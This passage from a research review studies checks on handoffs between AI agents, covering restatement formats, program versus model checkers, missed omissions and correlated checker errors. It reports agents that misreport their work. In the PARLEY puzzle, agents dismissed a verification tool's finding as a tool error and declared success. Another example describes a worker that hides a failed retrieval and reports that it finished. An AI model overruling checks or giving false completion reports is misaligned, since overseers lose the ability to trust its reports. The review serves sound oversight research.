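*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) measured several of these faults in the same system. In this benchmark, models build AI agents for a simulated business. An orchestrator interviews the customer, then delegates the programming to a coding agent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes and any files already in the workspace. The finished software has to use certain exact field names, for instance to find an attached document. Srivastava and colleagues could trace where each name went missing by searching for it in what the orchestrator knew, what it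 wrote and the resulting code.

In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name of the attachment field but never passed it on. Among tasks that involved attachments, the rate was 23%. Another 25 builds got the names of the response fields wrong. In 19 of these, the orchestrator had never obtained the names from the customer, and in the other six, the coding agent had received them but still got them wrong. In most of these builds, therefore, the coding agent never received the names it needed.

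This may not hold for other kinds of information. Srivastava and colleagues chose field names because a program can count them, whereas a phrase like "inactive accounts" is open to interpretation. The orchestrator had instructions to include relevant context, but none to copy the names exactly. Stronger models did better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the attachment field's name, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds. In a task that involved reviewing documents for policy violations, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest.

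In one of the failed builds, the orchestrator told the coding agent that the document's text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed at three possible field names, all wrong, so the finished program never received the contract it had to review. A confirm-before-execute gate would have missed the problem if the coding agent had only said "I will write a program that reads the document from the input and reviews it", because that restatement matches the handoff. If the coding agent had instead stated that it would look for the text under "content", "data" or "b64", the orchestrator could have noticed that none of these was right. To reveal such an omission, a restatement has to include the guesses the receiver made to fill the gap. The checker also has to use what the sender knew, because the handoff doesn't contain the missing information.

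Senders also add details. Stojanovska and colleagues found orchestrators adding unsupported ones to the queries they delegated, as with the song by Lord Huron. They note that models do this even without delegation, so handoffs aren't the only cause. An invented detail is easier to catch than a missing one because it appears in the restatement.

Requirements that the sender never learned are the hardest for a gate to catch. The user might read the restatement and notice that the charities are missing, but another agent could notice only if it had something else to compare against, such as a company policy. Liu's chains had a similar problem. A rule that nobody had worked out yet couldn't appear in any note, so a checker couldn't have found it by comparing the restatement with the note.

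Adding a gate at every link may not help when an agent in the middle alters an instruction. That agent can restate its instruction accurately, pass the first gate, and then write a handoff that weakens a rule about deletion. The worker restates that handoff accurately and passes the second gate. The change shows up only if someone compares the worker's restatement with the handoff the middle agent received or with the user's request.

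A misreading by the receiver is the simplest case to check, because the checker needs only the handoff. But an observer can't always tell whether a misreading has occurred. The six coding errors in Srivastava and colleagues' study could have come from agents that misunderstood the field names or from agents that understood them but made mistakes while writing the code. A restatement could have exposed only the misunderstandings.

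Some information gets lost when workers report back, and a gate on instructions doesn't prevent this. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, an orchestrator told a worker to get GDP figures from the World Bank's website. The worker couldn't retrieve them but didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing workers to report such failures brought only limited gains. In the archiving job, the worker might restate its task correctly, find that it can't open the list of disputes, archive the accounts anyway and report that it has finished.

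## What the receiving agent says back

Some forms of restatement expose a misreading much better than others. The table shows five ways a worker that has understood the archiving job could restate it.

| Form | What the worker sends back |
|---|---|
| Word-for-word echo | "Archive accounts inactive for 12 months. Leave out any with an open dispute. Delete nothing until finance approves." |
| Paraphrase | "I will archive the accounts that nobody has logged into for a year, skip those with an unresolved dispute, and hold off on deleting anything until finance has agreed." |
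| Filled-in fields | Goal: move inactive accounts to the archive. Scope: accounts with no login in the past 12 months. Exceptions: accounts with an open dispute. Prerequisites: finance's approval before any deletion. Stop conditions: stop and report if the list of disputes won't open. |
| Machine-checkable conditions | For each account archived: `last_login` is more than 12 months ago and `open_disputes` is 0. For each account deleted: `finance_approved` is true. |
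| Plan or dry run | "I would archive the 4,012 accounts in the attached list. I would skip 37 inactive accounts that have an open dispute. I would delete none." |

An echo, which repeats the instruction word for word, is the weakest form of confirmation. It shows when a message was cut off, and a program can check it exactly with very little computation. But an agent can copy the words without understanding them. For example, an agent that takes "inactive" to mean "no purchases" sends back the same text as one that takes it to mean "no logins".

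A paraphrase commits the worker to an interpretation wherever it changes the words. In the table, the worker replaces "inactive" with "nobody has logged into", so a sender who meant accounts with no purchases has a chance to object. If the worker repeats a vague word, the ambiguity stays hidden. A worker might also understand the exception but paraphrase it wrongly, writing "skip accounts that owe us money" when the exception covers accounts with an open dispute. The checker then either stops a worker that had understood its job or approves a wrong sentence that the worker may later follow.

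Filled-in fields expose omissions better than a paraphrase does. A worker that forgets the exception for disputes can leave it out of a paraphrase, but on a form it has to write "Exceptions: none", which contradicts the handoff. Fields also reveal decisions that the handoff left to the worker. This handoff didn't say what to do if the list of disputes won't open, so the worker's answer under "stop conditions" lets the sender correct its plan in advance. *ScopeAct* (2026), a system of agents that operate phone apps, puts similar information into the handoff itself. Its "Delegation Contract" specifies what one agent tells another about a subgoal and when the second agent must return control. If the worker's form had the same fields as the handoff, a checker could compare the two field by field.

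A response divided into fixed fields leaves out anything that has no field, and it can obscure how the entries relate to each other. If the worker had written only "finance's approval" under prerequisites, a reader couldn't tell whether the approval applied to the deletions or to the whole job. Very small models can also struggle with the format, as one did with JSON in Zeng's relay experiment.

Machine-checkable conditions settle ambiguities that the other forms can leave open. A database is unlikely to have a column for "activity", so the worker has to choose between logins and purchases, and the choice is visible. A program can also apply the conditions during the job, and stop the worker from archiving a disputed account even if the worker has lost track of that exception. But the program can't check whether the conditions themselves are right. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system that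 carries out plans written in ordinary language, in which a language model derives the constraints for a correct execution from the task. If the model misreads the task, the system may enforce the wrong constraints.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a record of the task's state constrained an agent making bookings, while the task rules and the model stayed fixed. At every setting short of enforcement, more capable agents did better. Enforcement made it impossible to commit a booking that violated the record, and results were then about the same for all agents. They depended on whether the record was correct rather than on whether the agent obeyed it.

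A plan or dry run shows what would happen if the worker went ahead. If the worker has misread "12 months" as "12 days", its conditions differ from the sender's by only one word, but the list of accounts may be ten times as long as the sender expected. A user who never thought to mention charities may also notice one on the list. Several coding tools already ask users to approve a plan before the agent edits anything.

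A dry run covers only today's data. If no inactive account has an open dispute today, a worker that omits the exception produces the same list as one that applies it. If a customer then opens a dispute before the job runs, only the second worker will skip that account. The first worker passes the dry run by luck, like the company commanders who chose the right action for the wrong reason. A dry run also requires the worker to do much of the job in advance, with permission to read the records but not to change them.

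No experiment appears to have compared all five forms on the same handoffs, so choosing between them mostly requires reasoning like this. The forms can also be combined. For the archiving job, a sensible restatement might use fields for the whole instruction, an exact condition for "inactive" and a dry run before the worker changes anything.

### Restatements that a program can run

*GenCoord* takes the machine-checkable form furthest. Its agents work in pairs in Minecraft, and each knows something its partner needs. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, while agent B sees which of them has the job of making it. A should hand over planks if B has the job, or deliver the finished table if A does.

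An agent proposes a division of work by listing, in a compact code, its own steps and the steps it wants from its partner. A program parses the proposal and checks the agents, skills, items, destinations and order of steps. It forms a commitment only if the two sides agree on what will be transferred and no step depends on its own completion. After the agents act, the program inspects inventories and the game world to see whether the item arrived and the promised result exists.

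A complete request spells out the partner's steps, so the receiver can be an ordinary program that validates the steps and carries them out, with no language model. When the researchers gave the same requests to both kinds of receiver, the two formed the same commitments. Using a program removes the risk that the receiver will misread the request, but it requires the sender to express the task exactly, which can be hard for a small model. In a separate test, where the message had to contain all the task structure that the receiver lacked, the local model wrote a complete message only 43.1% of the time.

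The code also saved time. With small local models, pairs completed all 128 test tasks whether they used the code, JSON with the same fields, or free-form conversation. Reaching a commitment took a median of 2.3 seconds with the code and 7.1 with either JSON or conversation. Structure alone therefore saved almost no time, and the gain came from writing less. With a larger hosted model (DeepSeek), the code succeeded in all 768 trials and conversation in 766, but conversation produced 2.8 times as much output.

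The failures matter more for a gate than the savings. In one set of runs, the system had to work out the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 tasks that failed after the agents formed a commitment, 2,181 failed because the assignment was wrong, even though the agents did exactly what they had committed to do. The other 17 failed during execution. In another test, the researchers deliberately gave an agent its partner's feedback for a different assignment. The pairs formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled every one, but no trial achieved the original task.

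An executable restatement can therefore run correctly and still misstate the request. If the archiving worker's conditions leave out disputes, a program can parse them, run them and confirm that every archived account met them. Someone still has to compare the conditions with the request to catch the omission. *GenCoord* is also an easy setting for exact messages, since its agents share a fixed set of skills, the world doesn't change unexpectedly, and each task template has only two possible assignments. A company's instructions about its customers vary far more.

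### Restatements that the checker can understand

The other forms depend on the checker understanding the worker's words. Jiang and colleagues, who found that 54% of agents' replies to people were unusable, also tested ways to improve them. They counted a reply as usable if it answered the request, was in the requester's language, and could be interpreted from what the requester had already seen. A language model in the requester's position did most of the judging. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators about as well as individual annotators did.

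Choosing a capable model isn't enough to solve the problem. Claude Opus 5 had the highest failure rate, at 82%, and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest, at 30%. Replies failed 70% of the time after three or more rounds of tool use, and 48% of the time without any. The 48% figure is the better guide to restatements, because they come before the work.

Agents can also carry private labels from one task to the next. Of the labels that agents had made up, 23% first appeared in notes from earlier sessions, which the system loaded at the start of a new one. A worker that keeps such notes between jobs could therefore use private labels in its first restatement.

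Jiang and colleagues had the agents write their replies again at 256 points in these collaborations, under different instructions. They also had a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite the original replies.

| Treatment | Unusable replies | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| Notice that the user hasn't seen the agent's work | 50% | 1.34 |
| The same notice plus a list of what the reply must contain | 43% | 1.07 |
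| Rewrite by a second model, with the notice and list | 36% | 1.13 |

The notice alone made no significant difference. The list told the agent to answer the latest message first, give the result and the next step, say where the user could check the evidence, and "define any name they have not seen". Human annotators who didn't know which version they were reading confirmed the benefit of rewriting. On a sample of 83 replies, the share who found a reply unusable fell from 52% to 32%.

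A prompt for restatements can use the list. "Name each action and exception, and define every term that isn't in the handoff" gives the worker specific steps, while "Remember that the sender can't see your notes" will probably do little. The readers in this study were people or a model standing in for a person, so the size of the benefit may differ when the checker is another agent.

In a gate, the agent that will act on the restatement has to write it. Having a second model rewrite it is a bad idea, even though that worked best for replies. There, the rewriter used the full record of the work to correct and complete the text. A rewriter that saw the handoff could likewise restore an exception that the worker had missed. The checker would then approve an accurate restatement, and the worker could still proceed without applying the exception.

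### Whether restating helps the receiver

Restating the task might also help the worker, even if nobody reads the restatement. Almost all the evidence comes from models answering test questions. In an early study, *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question before answering it. Average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%. The gains were largest on tasks where GPT-4 had done badly, such as joining the last letters of four names (21% to 87%), and small on everyday common-sense questions (84% to 85%). Weaker models gained less, and on one task two of them did slightly worse.

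One task was to say whether a famous person was born in an "even month", which GPT-4 sometimes took to mean a month with an even number of days. Rephrasing the question raised its accuracy from 58% to 84%, apparently because it made the model settle on a meaning before answering. The intended meaning of a test question is usually the most natural one, but a worker that expands "inactive" to "no logins" in a delegated job may be guessing, and rephrasing doesn't show whether the guess is right.

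*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) had models repeat or rephrase a question before answering it. This generally helped, and word-for-word repetition often helped about as much as rephrasing. An echo may therefore help the worker nearly as much as a paraphrase, but it gives the checker much less information.

The same study shows that replacing an instruction with a rephrasing can reduce accuracy. On questions about passages of population statistics, an OpenAI model called code-davinci-002 got 56.8% right from the original text. It got 65.2% right when it also wrote a version that put the question first and used both, but only 28.2% with the rewritten version alone. Mekala and colleagues found that rephrasings of long passages had lost information. Other styles of rephrasing did little harm on their own, but none did as well as the original and the rephrasing together. On school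 mathematics problems, using three rephrasings instead of one lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 63.2%.

A worker should therefore keep the handoff in its context while it acts, even after the checker has approved its restatement. The two-step version of *Rephrase and Respond* similarly gives the answering model both the original question and the rephrased one.

#### Repetition and attention

Later studies repeated the input instead of asking the model to restate it, and their results seem to conflict. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets, with the question appearing in the prompt one, three or five times, and found no significant effect. The largest gain was six percentage points, for a small model answering without the passage. Adding paraphrases of the question didn't help either, and accuracy sometimes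 fell slightly.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of repeating the entire prompt on seven models told not to reason before answering. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. In the most dramatic case, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so extra length can't explain the gains.

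Leviathan and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to others. In most language models, attention relates a word only to the words before it. If a prompt gives the answer options before the question, the model has to process the options without the question. If the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word of the second. The results fit this explanation, since repetition helped more when the options came first. In the archiving handoff, the model likewise processes "archive accounts" before it reaches the exception. With a second copy, it could process those words again using the exception from the first.

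This might also explain the null result, because Shaier and colleagues repeated the question but not the passage. However, they also tried placing the question both before and after the passage, which should have let the model process the passage with the question in mind, and that didn't help. Their tasks may have left too little room for improvement, since GPT-4o-mini was already right 99% of the time on one set of questions. Leviathan and colleagues, by contrast, designed two of their tasks to show the benefit, including the list of names. Repetition seems to help when the order of the text makes a task hard, and may do nothing otherwise.

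#### Reasoning models

The benefit of repetition mostly disappears when models reason before they answer. When Leviathan and colleagues told models to think step by step, repetition gave five wins, one loss and 22 ties. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating a text question raised the model's score by 3.1 points when it had to answer directly, but by only 0.7 when it could reason first.

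A likely reason is that reasoning models already restate the question to themselves. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found such restatements at the start of 71–86% of reasoning traces from three open models working on school mathematics problems. To test whether this helps, they took problems that models had got wrong, cut the reasoning off halfway and let the model continue. In one version, they first inserted a sentence about needing to look back at the question. The added sentence raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 26% for one reasoning model and from 21% to 29% for another, but made no difference for a model without reasoning training.

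Most leading agents in 2026 reason before they act, so a compulsory restatement probably adds little to their understanding. Its main value is that someone else can check it. There are two likely exceptions. Cheap workers that run without reasoning may benefit from a repeated handoff, which costs little because the model reads the extra text instead of writing it. Handoffs that include images may also be worth repeating. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating an image and its question together raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score by 1.4 points even when the model could reason. They attribute this to reasoning producing only text, which can't change how the model processed the image before it saw the question.

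In the experiment with interrupted reasoning, Hao and colleagues also measured the probability a model assigned to its own reasoning with and without the opening restatement. The restatement raised that probability for both correct and incorrect solutions, and the increase was slightly larger for incorrect ones. They suggest that restating may act as a form of confirmation bias, making the model more confident in flawed reasoning. The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. If the same happens in delegation, a worker that misreads its handoff could become harder to correct after restating the misreading with nobody to check it. When a checker does reject a restatement, removing it from the worker's context may be safer than leaving it there beside the correction.

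## Who checks the restatement, and how well

The four kinds of checker differ in what they can compare a restatement with and in how likely they are to make the same mistake as the worker.

| Checker | What it can compare the restatement with | Mistakes it may share with the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Its own handoff, the request it received and anything else it knows about the job | Errors it put into the handoff, and misreadings common to both models |
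| Third agent | Whatever the developer shows it | Misreadings common to both models |
| Program | Fields or conditions in an exact form | Errors in those conditions, if a model wrote them |
| Person | The request, and wishes that nobody wrote down | Few that come from the way models read |

The sender is the obvious choice to check the restatement because it already has the details of the job. In many of the failed *AppSci-Bench* builds, the orchestrator had the field name that the coding agent lacked, so it could have corrected a wrong guess. But a sender is likely to approve a restatement that repeats its own mistakes. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators added more information to the queries they delegated than single agents added to their own searches. If an orchestrator has mistaken a novel for a song, it will approve the worker's plan to look up the song unless it goes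 back to the user's exact words.

A third agent doesn't start with the sender's assumptions, but it can use only what the developer shows it. A fresh start may also matter less than expected. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model that had written them scored 27.1% when it reviewed them in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, on a measure (F1) that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The difference wasn't significant, and the test was imperfect because the reviewer in the new session didn't see the original request and Song couldn't confirm that all the records of these reviews were unedited model output.

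A program can compare only what somebody has put into an exact form. It can detect that "Exceptions: none" differs from "Exceptions: accounts with an open dispute", but not whether "skip contested accounts" means the same as "leave out any with an open dispute".

A person checking the restatement may remember a wish that was never written down, such as the one about charities' accounts. But people also miss errors, as the controllers on the Volpe tapes did, and those who approve many requests can start approving them out of habit.

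### Noticing what is missing

The worker that dropped the exception for disputes sent back a restatement in which every statement was true. Language models are much worse at catching an omission like this than at catching a false statement.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI checkers detect incorrect and missing facts in medical notes. Many doctors now use AI to draft a note from the transcript of a consultation, and a second model can check the note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. Eight versions of the checker identified the flawed note 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

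The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the same point about summaries. A checker can compare each sentence of a restatement with the handoff, but if the restatement leaves out disputes, no sentence prompts the checker to think about them.

Fox and colleagues tried rewording the checker's prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically, but none of these made its verdicts usable. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One system that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Even these better methods missed most of the notes with omissions. However, the consultations contain 25 to 33 important facts on average,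 whereas the archiving handoff has only three requirements. A checker prompted with "Does the restatement exclude accounts with an open dispute?" has an easier task than one prompted with "Is anything missing?", and should do better.

People may not share this difficulty with catching omissions. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

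*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), an older test, put models in almost exactly the position of a gate's checker. It gave them an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that scored at least 86% at finding inserted lines scored 56.9% lower on average at finding missing ones. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a problem for a gate because a worker may well drop only one requirement. Those models are now old, but Fox and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still have the problem.

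In *AbsenceBench*, marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. A checker normally can't add these placeholders, because it doesn't know where the gaps are. But a restatement with fixed fields has a similar effect, since a forgotten exception shows up as "Exceptions: none".

Checkers can also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each of 269 constraints had survived after a model summarised an agent's earlier work. They agreed on 88.8% of the constraints, but most had plainly survived. They agreed on only 43 of the 73 constraints that at least one of them judged lost. GPT-5.6 Sol was generally stricter. If a handoff says "delete nothing until finance approves" and the restatement says "check with finance about deletions", a strict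 checker will flag the change, but a lenient one may not. Developers therefore need to tell the checker how much a condition may change before it counts as lost.

Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a check that replaces one fact in the source with an alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary, rather than asking a model to judge the summary. In the archiving job, one could change "open dispute" to "unpaid invoice" in the handoff. This should make a restatement that mentions disputes much less likely but barely affect one that omits the exception. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the check gave a useful signal, but the signal also depended on the summary's wording, so it isn't yet a reliable test of meaning.

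### Testing decisions with a program

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared a program and a model as checkers in the same multi-agent system. They generated 48 business requests, each with three settings to decide and two mandatory requirements. In one request, granting administrator rights requires turning on a security review, and the vendor's VPN access must be off whenever the review is on. The request also says the team would like the vendor to have both administrator rights and VPN access, so an agent that forgets a requirement and follows these preferences is likely to break it.

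When the program is the checker, an orchestrator reads the request and writes the handoff. Two workers propose values for their own settings, and a merger agent makes the final decision.

1. The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word from the request and writes a condition beside it, such as "if `security_review` is 1, then `vendor_vpn` is 0".
2. The program discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose condition isn't in a valid form.
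3. When the merger has decided, the program tests the decision against every condition on the list.
4. If the decision breaks a condition, the merger sees its earlier answer and the requirements it broke, and gets one repair round.
5. If the new decision also breaks a condition, the system fails closed.

The program checks a decision against extracted requirements, and no worker restates its instruction, so this isn't a confirm-before-execute gate. But the list of requirements resembles a restatement, because a model has read a request and put it into its own terms. The program checks the quotations but not whether the conditions mean the same thing.

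Chen and colleagues first ran the system with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows how the 48 runs ended when nobody was attacking the system.

| Handoff and checker | Correct decision (%) | Decision that broke a requirement (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoff, no checker | 43.8 | 56.2 | 0 |
| Structured handoff, model checker | 35.4 | 18.8 | 45.8 |
| Orchestrator's requirement list (unsigned), program checker | 47.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
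| Perfect requirement list, program checker | 60.4 | 0 | 39.6 |

In the third row, one more run (2.1%) failed because the orchestrator produced no usable list. In the fourth row, the researchers supplied the correct conditions.

The program reduced the number of runs that broke a requirement from 27 to 7, but mostly by stopping them. The system abstained in 17 runs, and only two more runs ended correctly than with no checker. The merger's first decision broke a real requirement 64.6% of the time, and a list of the requirements it had broken often didn't help it find a valid answer. Even with a perfect list, the merger failed twice in almost 40% of runs. A system that abstains a third of the time may be acceptable for work that can wait but of little use for work with a tight deadline.

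#### The list limits the checker

The perfect list eliminated violations, so those in the third row came from faults in the orchestrator's lists. These lists had 85.1% of the mandatory requirements in exactly the right form. The rest were missing or had a wrong condition, so the program couldn't enforce them correctly.

The orchestrator also recorded preferences as mandatory, and these made up 54 of the 139 items that passed the program's checks. The program let them through because their quotations were genuine. If a list makes both the security rules and the team's conflicting wishes mandatory, the merger may have no acceptable answer left, and the system abstains unnecessarily. This helps explain why more runs ended correctly with the perfect list.

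Chen and colleagues then tried checking the list against the request before anyone used it, which is closer to what a gate does. A program looked for words such as "must" and "never" in the request and refused to continue if the list didn't cover every sentence that contained one. It also refused lists that marked preferences as mandatory. The researchers applied the check to recorded runs from Qwen3-8B and two other models. Of the runs without an attack, 17 had broken a requirement, and the check would have stopped 16 of them. It would also have stopped 5 of the 72 runs that had ended correctly.

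That result is excellent, but it's a best case, because the researchers wrote the word lists with the sentence patterns of their own requests in mind. Real instructions don't mark their requirements as clearly. "Leave out any with an open dispute" contains no "must", "only" or "never", so a check of this kind could miss it. Chen and colleagues also recommend that a person confirm any requirement that authorises an irreversible action, but they didn't test this.

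Digitally signing the list protected it from changes as it passed between agents, but did not help when the orchestrator had extracted the wrong requirements.

#### Program against model

To compare the two checkers directly, Chen and colleagues had a model review the same decisions as the program, but did not let it block them. Of 61 decisions that broke a real requirement, all from runs under attack, the program flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the model's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the program's.

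Both checkers received the orchestrator's list and the final decision, but not the user's request. The model could therefore have applied the same conditions as the program, and its extra misses suggest that it applied them badly. A better prompt or a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The task also suited the program because every requirement was a rule about three numbers, and a requirement like "use a respectful tone with customers" can't be written that way.

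The other two models gave quite different results, again without an attack. Each ran 36 of the requests.

| Model | Checker | Correct (%) | Broke a requirement (%) | Abstained (%) | No usable list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | Model | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | Program | 63.9 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 22.2 |
| gemma-4-12b | None | 91.7 | 8.3 | 0 | – |
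| gemma-4-12b | Model | 91.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 | – |
| gemma-4-12b | Program | 77.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 0 |

These models rarely broke a requirement when they had only a structured handoff, so a checker had little to catch. The list gave them new ways to fail. In 8 of its 36 runs, gpt-oss-20b wrote a list that the program couldn't use. In other runs, the orchestrator got a condition wrong and the program enforced it. A merger that had decided correctly may then receive a false alarm and switch to a wrong answer. Broken requirements rose by only three runs for each model, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the increases were significant. The loss of correct decisions was much larger.

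A model checker did no harm in these runs and slightly reduced the number of violations. With Qwen3-8B, the checker had stopped so many runs that fewer ended correctly than without it. Whether an exact requirement list is worth using therefore depends on how often the agents make mistakes without one and how well they can write it.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The only commercial one was GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, which Chen and colleagues tried on 12 requests. It broke no requirements with a structured handoff and one with the program-checked list. They didn't test a flagship model, which would probably write better lists but presumably also make fewer of the mistakes the lists are meant to catch. These requests had only two requirements each, so the mistakes might return on harder jobs.

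### When agents overrule a check

The program in Chen and colleagues' system could block a decision, but when a tool can only report a problem, the agents may explain it away. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) had pairs of agents solve puzzles in which each partner had different information or abilities. In one puzzle, the agents had to reproduce a pattern on a three-by-three grid, but one could place only Xs and the other only Os. During one attempt, a tool reported one remaining difference. The agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the discrepancy on "an error in the verification system".

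That was a single conversation, and both agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model. But trouble with feedback was common in the 400 conversations that Hernandez and Wilson analysed. In 78.5% of the failed ones, the agents at least once ignored feedback or failed to make use of it, against 21.5% of the successful ones. (GPT-4o also did the classifying, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Mistakes in verifying progress, which include declaring success too early, were more common in successful conversations (89.3%) than in failed ones (70.3%). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs checked their work more often and so had more chances to make mistakes they could still recover from. The agents in these puzzles could usually try again, but an agent that deletes records may not be able to.

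A gate shouldn't rely on the sender and receiver agreeing that they understand each other, because two agents that share a mistake will agree as readily as two that are right. If a program finds a difference between the request and the restatement, the software that runs the agents should keep the archiving tool locked, even if the agents conclude that the program is wrong.

### Misreadings that the checker shares

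A checker may approve a misreading because it would have read the instruction the same way. If the worker and the checker both take "inactive" to mean "no logins" when the user meant "no purchases", even a careful checker has no reason to object.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one set of multiple-choice answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In another set, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often.

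Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. The judges gave weaker models better marks than they deserved, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models made by the same company as the judge. A gate faces the same problem if a strong orchestrator checks the restatement of a cheaper worker from the same family, which is a natural way to build a gate.

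*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models that solved more problems themselves were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong ones from other families. Checking solutions from a different family improved results the most, and self-checking improved them the least.

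In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in six small models that checked answers to questions about medical images. A checker's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself, after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The checkers judged the answers in a fresh context and weren't told which model had written them.

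Hiding the worker's restatement from the checker may not prevent this. The checker would write its own restatement from the handoff, and a program or another model would compare the two. In a similar test, Jin and colleagues had the model solve the problem again without seeing its earlier answer. When the earlier answer was wrong, the model repeated or came close to the same error 79% of the time.

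They had more success with a narrower question. Their method finds a detail in the image that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one, has the model describe that detail without seeing either answer, and then checks which answer the description supports. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer. Similarly, instead of asking whether the restatement is right, a gate's checker could ask what should happen to an account that has had no logins for two years and has an open dispute. Under the handoff, the account should be left alone, but under the faulty restatement it should be archived. Nobody appears to have tested this on restatements.

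#### Different companies may not be enough

Using a checker from another company to avoid shared mistakes may help less than it once did. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much the same with newer models that judged which of two responses was better. The correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Google models. These results are hard to reconcile with the advantage Lu and colleagues found for checking across model families, but that study used older open models and problems with definite answers.

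Adding more checkers is no easy solution either. A standard formula converts a group of checkers with related errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of checkers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues' main group had ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, so it provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Two checkers with a correlation of 0.42 provide about as much as 1.4 independent ones. The formula measures how much independent information a group provides, but it doesn't predict how many errors the group will catch.

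Small models made different mistakes from leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07, but they also made many more. A group of six leading and five small models chose correctly by majority vote 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task closer to a gate's comparison. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were ambiguous, which makes them harder than most instructions but similar to the ones that cause misunderstandings.

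The same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators, which supports using a person when a shared misreading would be serious. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, even if most of them had misread a sentence in the same way.

The pattern also appears in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

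A second model can still help if it's a good enough reviewer. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being different. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one. Together with the other results, this suggests choosing a checker for its ability first, and preferring one from another family when candidates are about equally good.

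### The missing trial

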